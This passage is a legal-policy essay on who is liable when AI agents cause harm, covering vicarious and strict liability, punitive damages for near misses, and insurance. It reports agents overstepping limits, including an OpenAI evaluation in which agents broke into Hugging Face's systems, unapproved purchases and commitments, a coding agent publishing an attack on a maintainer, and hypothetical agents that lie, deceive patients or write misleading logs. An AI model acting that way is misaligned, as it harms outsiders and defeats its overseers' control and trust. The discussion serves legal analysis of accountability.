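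A court could avoid the obstacle by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and holding the company liable if so. The institute calls this the "Fictive Approach" and warns that it can hide important differences between people and AI systems. The warning is justified for negligence claims. A human bookkeeper might reasonably miss one odd payment among 10,000, but it is unclear whether the same excuse should cover an agent that can check them all in a minute. The approach causes fewer problems for fraud or a break-in, which are wrong however skilled the person is.

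Other lawyers prefer to focus on the humans. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre arguing that an agent's autonomy does not by itself create a gap in responsibility. That is a good answer to a company that blames its software, but, like California's section 1714.46, it leaves the victim to find some other basis for making the company pay. Vicarious liability appeals because the victim would not have to prove the company's own fault.

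### Who the employer would be

An agent's behaviour depends on the developer that trained it, the deployer that gave it tools and the user who set its task. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish which of them must pay when an agent goes rogue.

Cases about borrowed workers offer some guidance. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), the Liverpool harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm loading a ship, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The hire contract stated that the driver was the firm's servant, but the House of Lords held the board liable because the firm could tell him which cargo to move but not how to work the crane.

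An AI laboratory that supplies a model to other businesses resembles the harbour board, because its customers choose the tasks but its training largely determines how the model carries them out. The case also suggests that a laboratory could not avoid a third party's claim by stating in its terms of service that the customer is responsible. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz likewise points out that contracts between AI vendors and their business customers do not bind consumers. Such contracts can still determine which company reimburses the other.

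Most deployers have more control over their agents than the firm that hired the crane had over its driver. They write standing instructions, choose which accounts the agent can reach and can require it to ask for approval. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), an English court held two companies liable in equal shares for a worker who flooded a factory, because both were entitled to tell him how to work. Sharing liability would also suit many cases involving AI agents. If an agent empties the wrong bank account, the deployer could have withheld access to the account and the developer could have trained the agent to check first.

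The law professor Christina Lee thinks existing categories do not fit developers well. She calls developers "shadow principals", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because they keep influencing agents that nominally work for somebody else. A developer might configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer, without the shopper finding out. Lee proposes adapting duties such as an agent's duty of loyalty to take account of developers. That would help the shopper more than it would help a stranger whom the agent harms, since loyalty is owed to the person the agent serves.

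### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American court has already treated an AI vendor as an agent, though in a way that differs from employers' liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

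Federal laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She declined to distinguish between software and humans making such decisions, because doing so could gut the discrimination laws. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue the claim that Workday's tools disadvantaged protected groups, which does not require proof of intent.

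In *Mobley*, the agent is a company, Workday, which used its software to do the employers' work. Workday would be liable for its own breach of the statutes, whereas vicarious liability would make the employers pay for what Workday did. The court therefore did not need to decide whether software can commit a wrong. The ruling is most useful against a vendor whose product takes over a task that the law already regulates. A supplier that decides who gets a bank's loans might be in a similar position if the lending statute also covers agents. *Mobley*'s theory would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own tests and was not acting as anyone's agent.

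In May 2025, Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Workday had told the court that its tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. When Frankfurt Kurnit discussed the case in June 2026, the court had let the claims proceed but had not found that Workday's tools discriminate.

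### An agent that departs from its task

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) tries to adapt the rules about employees and contractors to AI agents without treating the agents as people. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together by fitting their plans to each other. Yao argues that an AI agent cannot really share a plan, but behaves enough like a partner that users supervise it less. Under this approach, a court would look for the point at which the agent departed from the plan its user had authorised.

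Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

- In **pure tool use**, a person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability applies.
- In **collaborative planning**, the human and the AI divide the work. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The user is not automatically liable for methods she did not choose, and the developer or deployer may be liable for leaving the agent unconstrained. If the AI gives advice and a human acts on it, as when a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, the rules on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation divide the blame.
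- In **autonomous drift**, the agent replaces the user's goal with another. Yao treats this as a frolic. The user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

The categories apply to each harmful step rather than to a whole incident. A court would ask whether the logs show a human goal, whether a chain of subgoals connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the agent's permissions allowed the step. It would also ask whether the agent did something risky, such as spending a large sum, without asking for confirmation.

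Suppose a bakery tells its agent to collect an unpaid bill from a café, and the agent puts pressure on the café by falsely telling its suppliers that the café is bankrupt. The lie is a means of collecting the debt, so it is collaborative planning even though nobody authorised it. If the agent instead breaks into the café's computer and uses it to mine cryptocurrency for reasons unrelated to the bill, that is drift. If a human debt collector employed by the bakery did these things, the bakery would probably be liable for the lie but not for the mining. Under Yao's scheme, the bakery would ordinarily be liable for neither, and the café would have to pursue the companies behind the agent.

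The contractor rule rewards users for paying less attention. A bakery that approved every message would be more exposed to liability than one that let the agent send them unreviewed. Yao partly addresses this by reducing protection for users who knowingly give an agent blanket authority. But an AI agent, unlike a human contractor, can't be sued and has no assets or insurance, so if the developer and deployer both took reasonable care, nobody has to compensate the victim of the lie.

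The rule on drift has a different weakness, because product liability would probably not cover the café's losses, which would be mainly financial.

Yao's sorting rule depends heavily on the logs, which the developer or deployer usually controls. Yao would let courts hold missing or altered logs against whoever kept them. Even a complete log can mislead, because the agent may write down a plausible reason for whatever it does. If an agent had recorded that it was mining cryptocurrency to pay off the café's debt, the log would have linked the mining to its user's goal.

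In California, section 1714.46 may also block the bakery's best defence, that its agent was on a frolic, because that defence closely resembles blaming the AI. The bakery could reply that it is denying part of the claimant's case, since a claimant who relies on employers' liability must prove that the act was within the scope of employment.

In two of Yao's own examples, agents chose unauthorised means while still pursuing their assigned tasks. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay that sum, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. In the other case, a coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to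 find bugs and blog about its work, and did not read the post before it was published.

Yao would require agents to get confirmation before such steps, disclose uncertainty, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. Confirmation would probably have prevented both incidents.

Under Yao's test, the Hugging Face intrusion probably was not a frolic, although it looks like the clearest case of one. The agents broke in to do well on an evaluation OpenAI had set. Since OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, the classification would affect what Hugging Face had to prove but not whom it could sue.

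### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous activities avoids these puzzles because it does not require a wrong by anyone. It comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to seal old mine shafts underneath. The water broke through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless, and he would not normally have had to pay for his contractors' mistake. The House of Lords held him liable anyway, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

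American courts often consult the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute. Under the most recent one, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common usage.

Blasting meets both conditions, but driving fails the second because most adults drive. Many courts still use an older version of the test, under which they also consider whether the activity suits its location and whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

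Using an agent to book flights clearly fails this test. Evaluating how well powerful agents can hack is a better candidate for strict liability, since only a few companies do it and an escaped agent could shut down a hospital. It is harder to show that the risk remains high even with reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the clean-up cost about $981,000. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the shipper because the chemical had not corroded the tank. Somebody had probably maintained or handled the car carelessly, and negligence law could deal with that.

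OpenAI could make the same argument. It found that its monitors would have raised the alarm a day before the breach. That finding hurts OpenAI in a negligence case, but in a strict liability case it suggests that careful testing can be reasonably safe. By contrast, a developer that claims nothing could have stopped its agents strengthens the case for strict liability. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, argues that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm outsiders, companies must ask whether negligence is an adequate framework.

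Even if a court treated such testing as abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face might not recover much. The rule covers physical harm, so the company would again have to argue that wiping and rebuilding its machines counts as property damage.

### Lions, dogs and cattle

The law of animals is an appealing model for AI agents because animals also act on their own but cannot commit a wrong. Someone who keeps a lion is strictly liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous, though many American states have passed stricter laws on dog bites.

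Under this rule, a shopping agent that has never caused harm resembles a dog. Once its developer has seen it break out of a sandbox, the developer knows about its dangerous tendency and should be liable for the next escape. A single incident can also put the developer on notice about thousands of agents, because copies of a model share the same tendencies, whereas one dog's bite reveals little about other dogs.

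Wandering farm animals are a closer comparison for agents that enter other people's computers. In most places, the owner of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land must pay for the crops they trample, even if the fence was sound. The owner is liable even if the cattle are not vicious, because cattle normally stray. An agent that keeps trying other routes when one is blocked behaves similarly. But these rules, too, cover physical damage, and judges developed them for animals whose behaviour people had known for centuries. People may not find out whether a new AI model is dangerous by nature, like a lion, or usually harmless, like a dog, until it has hurt somebody.

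### How much of a risky activity to undertake

The economist Steven Shavell gave a more general reason for strict liability in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980). A company can reduce the harm it does to others by doing risky things more carefully or less often. Negligence law gives it a reason to be careful, but once it has taken reasonable care, it doesn't have to pay for the harm that remains, so it has too little reason to cut back. Under strict liability, it has to pay for that harm too.

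Suppose an AI laboratory is deciding how many hacking tests to run. Monitoring a test costs $10,000 and reduces the expected harm to outsiders from $50,000 to $20,000, so monitoring is clearly reasonable. The most valuable test is worth $100,000 to the laboratory, and further tests are worth $60,000, $40,000, $25,000, $12,000 and $5,000.

With no liability, the laboratory runs all six tests without monitoring. Under negligence, it monitors each test and bears only the $10,000 cost, so it runs five. Under strict liability, each test costs it $30,000, including the expected harm, and it runs only three.

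| Rule | Tests | Value to the laboratory | Monitoring | Expected harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 6 | $242,000 | $0 | $300,000 | −$58,000 |
| Negligence | 5 | $237,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $87,000 |
| Strict liability | 3 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from having any liability at all. Strict liability adds $23,000 because it stops the laboratory from running two tests that cost society more than they are worth.

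In principle, a court could reach the same result by finding that running the fourth test was itself negligent. Ramakrishnan's argument that a developer may be careless simply by going ahead would allow this. But the court would have to know what each test was worth to the laboratory, which is much harder than checking whether somebody switched on a monitor. Under strict liability, the laboratory makes that calculation itself.

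The conclusion changes if the tests benefit other people. If the fourth test also produced $10,000 worth of safety knowledge for the rest of the industry, its total value would be $35,000 and it would be worth running. The laboratory would still cancel the test, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only part of the benefit. Shavell's argument is therefore strongest for activities whose benefits go mostly to the company, and weaker for safety research.

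Shavell also recognised that victims affect the risk. A company that can recover all its losses has less reason to protect its own systems. Courts can reduce its compensation if it was careless, for example by leaving passwords exposed, but they cannot as easily decide whether it put too much of its business online.

### The CLAIM Act

Congress could impose strict liability without waiting for courts to decide which activities are abnormally dangerous. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc writes that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

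The draft is meant to help people harmed by AI agents, including third parties who never dealt with the developer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that they could sue for damages. The café in the earlier example could therefore sue the laboratory behind the bakery's agent without showing that the laboratory's engineers had made a mistake. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not cover the lie, because it applies only to hacking. Even in hacking cases, a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable.

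Stanciuc mentions no defences. Under existing strict liability rules, a defendant can usually argue that it did not cause the harm, that the victim knowingly accepted the risk, or that the victim was partly to blame. Congress would also have to decide what happens when a user deliberately misuses an agent. Without a misuse defence, a developer could have to pay for frauds its customers planned and ordered, but a broad defence would let it forbid almost everything in its terms of service and then call every accident misuse. A sensible compromise would excuse the developer only if the misuse was deliberate and reasonable safeguards could not have prevented it, although that would reintroduce a question of negligence.

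The act's effect would depend just as much on how it defines harm. If harm includes financial loss, companies like Hugging Face could bring the claim that existing tort law may deny them. If it covers only injury and property damage, strict liability would add little in most cases involving agents that work through computers.

A narrower proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable only for catastrophic harms, and would classify their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, an older term for an abnormally dangerous one. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in a summary of the bill that strict liability would encourage developers to make models safe before release (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Victims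 could bring class actions within six years of discovering their injury, and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Developers could not shift this liability to their customers by contract. The bill would leave existing claims in place, so victims of smaller harms would keep their current remedies.

### The case against strict liability for all AI

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, thinks it would be a mistake to apply strict liability to all AI, though he accepts that it is tempting when nobody can explain what a neural network did. He points out that AI covers many activities, and that a single rule would ignore how much more dangerous an AI demolition robot is than an AI-enabled treadmill.

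This is a good objection to a law covering every AI system, but not to the Future of Life Institute's bill, which is limited to catastrophes. It also works better for deployers than for developers, because the company that runs the demolition robot knows how the robot is used, while the laboratory that supplied the underlying model may not know whether a customer is using the model for treadmills or demolition.

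Henderson also argues that negligence and product liability are flexible enough for most cases, as they have been for earlier technologies. He would leave catastrophic risks to legislation for particular fields and rely on insurance where an AI system causes harm without anyone committing a tort. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, disagrees that existing law is adequate and proposes three changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. Weil is more persuasive on rogue agents, because product liability does not cover an agent inside a laboratory and negligence often excludes financial losses. If victims have to insure themselves against those losses, developers have less reason to prevent them. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues on grounds of fairness that strict liability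 would move the risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

Henderson's last objection is that strict liability for AI alone would divide tort law, with one rule for machines and another for people doing the same work, and that no current theory of tort could justify the division. Suppose human lorry drivers have five accidents per million miles, two of them through carelessness, while AI drivers have three, and each accident does $100,000 of harm. A haulage company would pay $200,000 in damages per million miles with human drivers, since it is liable only when they are careless, and $300,000 with AI drivers under strict liability. If other costs were equal, it would keep the human drivers, and there would be two more accidents per million miles than with AI drivers.

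Shavell's theory cannot fully answer this objection, because it applies to risky activities in general and gives no reason to single out AI. Applying strict liability to human drivers as well would remove the distortion, but would change the law far beyond AI. Making the haulage company liable when an AI driver does something that would be careless in a human is another solution, but it would bring back the fiction that the Institute for Law & AI criticises. The objection is weaker where AI does something that people do not do in ordinary business. No company employs hundreds of people to attack a test environment for days, so strict liability for that kind of testing would not lead companies to replace AI with more dangerous humans.

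## Harms too large to pay

Even under strict liability, a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. A man with no savings or insurance who accidentally burns down a block of flats is judgment-proof, and so is a large company whose product kills a million people.

Friedman explains in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) that when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes, victims get only part of their compensation and the company has too little reason to protect them. For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

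Suppose an AI laboratory worth $100 billion is about to release an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm to other people is $10 billion. But the laboratory can lose no more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the laboratory's expected loss by only $50 million, so the laboratory has no financial reason to adopt it. The laboratory's expected loss would be the same if the disaster cost $20 trillion.

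Insurance raises the limit only a little. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says liability policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. A much larger catastrophe could stop the courts from working, and nobody could sue over human extinction.

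### Charging for near misses

Weil would make the company pay before a catastrophe, when one of its systems causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a far greater one. In his main example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks people into taking part and hides this from the staff. Some patients fall seriously ill and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages for the risk that a system willing to deceive people might have caused a harm too large for any company to pay for.

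The award depends on three numbers:

punitive damages = (probability of the catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe) ÷ probability of the near miss.

Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million. The company will pay for this risk only if a near miss happens, which has a 1% chance. For the company's expected payment before the release to equal the expected loss it imposes on everyone else, the award has to be $10 million divided by 0.01, or $1 billion.

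A precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe would now save the company $5 million on average. If a precaution halves only the chance of a near miss, the award doubles to $2 billion and the company saves nothing.

In the version in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), punitive damages also depend on how closely an injury is related to the catastrophic risk. The deceived patients would get a large share of the punitive damages if the measures that would have protected them would also make a catastrophe less likely. A customer whom the same system overcharged because of a rounding error would get little or nothing.

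Weil sometimes calculates damages without dividing by the probability of the near miss. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he imagines 100 patients who each suffer $100,000 of harm, and a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. He multiplies $1 trillion by 0.2% to get $2 billion and awards each patient $20 million. That is the right amount only if the near miss was certain to happen. If its chance was 10%, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the total award should have been $20 billion. Many companies could not pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

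### Legal limits on punitive damages

If the victims in the $1 billion example suffered $20 million of harm, the punitive damages would be 50 times their compensation. The US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected an award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be valid. At nine to one, the victims could get at most $180 million in punitive damages, so the company would expect to pay $1.8 million in punitive damages for a risk of $10 million. Even the punitive damages in *Benavides*, at less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation, face a challenge as excessive.

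Weil points out that some precedents allow higher ratios. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the potential loss would have fallen on the claimant. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not part of the case. Weil's awards would be based almost entirely on harm that such people could have suffered but did not.

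His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) acknowledges that no court has based punitive damages on unrealised risks in this way. He told Filan that a statute announcing the rule in advance might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that defendants have fair notice. Such a statute would help, but it would not remove the rule in *Philip Morris*.

State law is another barrier because it generally allows punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved. If a jury accepted that OpenAI's leaders had misunderstood the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, it probably could not award punitive damages.

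Weil would drop this requirement. He relies on a 1998 argument by Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky. They argued that if a company has to pay for only one in four of the injuries it causes, it should pay four times the compensation in that case, whether or not it meant any harm. Their argument covers injuries that nobody sues over, and Weil extends it to catastrophes that would make suing impossible. He concedes that courts have not followed Polinsky and Shavell and thinks legislatures are more likely to adopt his proposal.

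Punitive damages also express condemnation, and it seems wrong to condemn a company that took every reasonable precaution. That is a good reason not to call the payment punitive, but it does not justify letting companies impose the risk for free. A legislature could instead make the company pay a civil penalty to the state after a near miss. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but courts do not decide whether a fine is excessive by comparing it with a claimant's compensation.

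### Whether near misses happen

The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence that AI systems can fail seriously without causing a catastrophe. It resembles one of the near misses Weil described to Filan, in which a system gathers resources and takes over a server before people shut it down. But OpenAI's agents had a narrow goal and were running without the usual safeguards. A jury would have to decide how close the intrusion came to disaster.

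Smaller failures are even harder to connect to a catastrophe. Haykel (2025) describes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to get permission first. Haykel notes that the same failure could have led to a much larger purchase. But even an agent that bought a car without permission would not be much closer to causing a catastrophe.

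A near miss also matters under Weil's proposal only if somebody wins compensation. Many of the 80 losses of control that California alleges may have harmed nobody, and the economic-loss rule might prevent Hugging Face from recovering anything in negligence. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement. The formula therefore needs the probability of a near miss that leads to payment, which could be much lower than the probability of any near miss.

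In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil explains that how large a catastrophe punitive damages can cover depends on how common near misses are. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest loss a company can insure. If a company can insure $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion. With only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

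A very capable system might behave well until it could do enormous harm, in which case there would be no near miss first. Weil accepts that his proposal would work badly against such a system. But he argues that some dangerous systems will have narrow goals or act too soon to do enormous harm, and that for the proposal to work, companies need only think near misses are likely, even if none happens.

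Companies could also respond by training their systems to avoid small, embarrassing failures while leaving the underlying danger in place. Weil's adjustment for how closely an injury is related to the catastrophic risk is meant to discourage this. It works as long as some near misses still occur, but if a company eliminates them, courts will have no case in which to apply it. Weil suggests that regulators may need to approve systems before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

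### Estimating the probabilities

If a jury puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award in the earlier example rises from $1 billion to $10 billion. Expert estimates of AI risk also vary widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of the experts put it at 25% or more. Those estimates were for AI in general, so a jury could learn little from them about one particular agent.

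Weil would have specialists list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system is able to do it and the chance that it would do it if it could. If both are one in 1,000, the chance of that catastrophe is one in a million. The total expected harm across the list is a minimum, because the specialists may have missed something. The jury would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, and not raise its estimate just because something later went wrong.

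He argues that juries do not need to be accurate as long as they overestimate about as much as they underestimate, since companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. This works for moderate awards, but if an award that is ten times too high bankrupts a company, the company will not pay all of it, and the overestimate will not fully offset an award that is ten times too low. Random errors would therefore tend to make companies pay too little overall.

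Weil also says that regulators would have to estimate the same risks earlier and with less information. That is only partly true. A regulator can require a cheap monitor without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in 100,000, whereas a jury has to choose a number.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such awards to be so unpredictable that companies might invest in good lawyers rather than in safety. Trout would instead have the government charge developers of the most powerful models a fee for each training run, based on a regular survey of experts. The survey would reward answers that prove more common than the experts predicted, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

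The fee deals better with rare near misses, because developers would pay it even if nothing went wrong. But it would not make the estimates much more reliable, since experts can be honest and still be wrong.

### How insurance puts a price on risk

A founder who thinks catastrophic risk is science fiction will not worry much about a 1% chance of a $1 billion award. Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance, with higher coverage for more dangerous systems. Harvard Law School's announcement of his talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) presents the insurance requirement as part of a package with strict liability and punitive damages.

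Suppose a laboratory has to buy $5 billion of cover, and its insurer sees a one-in-1,000 chance each year of paying the full amount. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium will be $5 million a year. If better monitoring would cut the chance to one in 5,000, the premium would fall to $1 million. The laboratory then has a reason to spend up to $4 million a year on monitoring, even if its founder thinks the danger is imaginary. If it cannot find a policy it can afford, or investors willing to put up the money instead, it cannot release the system.

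Insurance can also make a company less careful because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can counteract this by leaving the company to pay part of each loss, inspecting its safety measures, and refusing to pay if it breaks the policy's conditions. Some insurers have even funded safety research. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance.

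Trout, who works for an insurer that specialises in AI, thinks compulsory insurance should cover only catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer owned jointly by the main AI developers. Each developer would have a reason to check on the others, since it would help pay for their disasters. Friedman would create a similar incentive by making the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company could not. Both ideas would increase the money available, but Weil has said that joint liability raises the maximum victims could recover by less than a factor of ten.

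Another obstacle is that California does not allow insurers to cover punitive damages, because insurance would let a company escape its punishment. Unless the state changed this rule, premiums there would not reflect the catastrophic risks that Weil's punitive damages are meant to charge for.

### What insurers can observe

An insurer can check whether a developer monitors its agents, limits what they can access and keeps logs. It can also demand a list of past escapes before selling a policy, whereas California had to use subpoenas to investigate OpenAI. But none of this will show how the next model will behave, and an update can quickly change the risk.

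Insurers usually rely on past claims, and there are few for AI agents. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. Experience with ordinary hacking may not help much. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), cyber insurers have struggled to determine which security measures reduce risk the most, despite asking their customers increasingly detailed questions. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, says standard cybersecurity measures did not help in 92% of AI incidents, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*.

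Losses from AI may also come all at once. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so an insurer can pay for them from other customers' premiums. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) warns that one fault could affect many of them together.

### Exclusions and new policies

Most business insurance was written without AI in mind, so a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an accident caused by AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to a report cited by Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. A think-tank warned in September 2026 that this could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

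Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In 2025 Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for certain policies, including those that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, added three optional exclusions for generative AI to general liability insurance. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that the broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. If the company that sold the pesticide-spraying agent had this exclusion in its policy, its insurer could refuse to pay the poisoned fruit pickers.

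The Verisk exclusions would matter less in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, because general liability insurance seldom covers purely financial losses. Cyber and professional liability policies matter more for those losses. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to exclude AI more aggressively from professional and directors' policies.

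In July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers were using the new exclusions, though more were asking state regulators for permission to use them. McMullin noted that some insurers might hold back because exclusions make a policy less attractive, or might cover AI for a higher premium. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

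The law firm Fenwick compares this to the history of cyber insurance, in which insurers first covered hacking by accident, then excluded it, and then sold separate policies for it. Separate policies for AI have begun to appear. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor its customers' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million*, 2026). Harbor should learn far more from monitoring agents than it would from a questionnaire, but a company that has raised $10 million could not pay for a catastrophe on its own.

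*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. It acknowledges that these bonds are hard to price because AI companies know much more about the risk than investors do.

All this makes compulsory insurance risky for developers. According to Ball, uncertainty about tort law in the 1980s left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. If Congress required cover that no insurer would sell, it would in effect ban the systems it applied to. Weil would accept this for a system that is too dangerous to insure. But insurers may also refuse because they know too little about the risk. Some exclusions treat an AI-written advertisement like an agent running a farm, which suggests that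 this is often the reason.

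## Binding the AI system itself

The law could also address the AI agent directly instead of the companies and people behind it. Suppose a shopkeeper tells his bookkeeping agent to leave cash sales out of his tax return. If the developer has designed the agent to obey the law, it refuses. If the law places a duty on the agent, filing a false return breaches the agent's duty as well as the shopkeeper's, even if the agent has no money to pay a fine. If the agent is a legal person, it can also own a bank account, make contracts, sue, and pay damages.

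A developer can train an agent to refuse illegal orders without any change in the law. A legislature can also give agents legal duties without giving them bank accounts, though at present they have neither. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Adrian McCullagh concludes from British, Australian and American law that AI systems cannot hold property, give legal consent or bear responsibility. On this view, "agent" in "AI agent" is a technical label with no legal meaning.

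### Agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for order it. The paper calls the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user's interests.

An AI henchman would obey most laws most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. It could be a better accomplice than a human, because it would not betray its user for a lighter sentence and the user could erase its memory. It might even hide its crimes from the user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. Developers would have a commercial reason to sell henchmen, because some customers would see every refusal as a defect.

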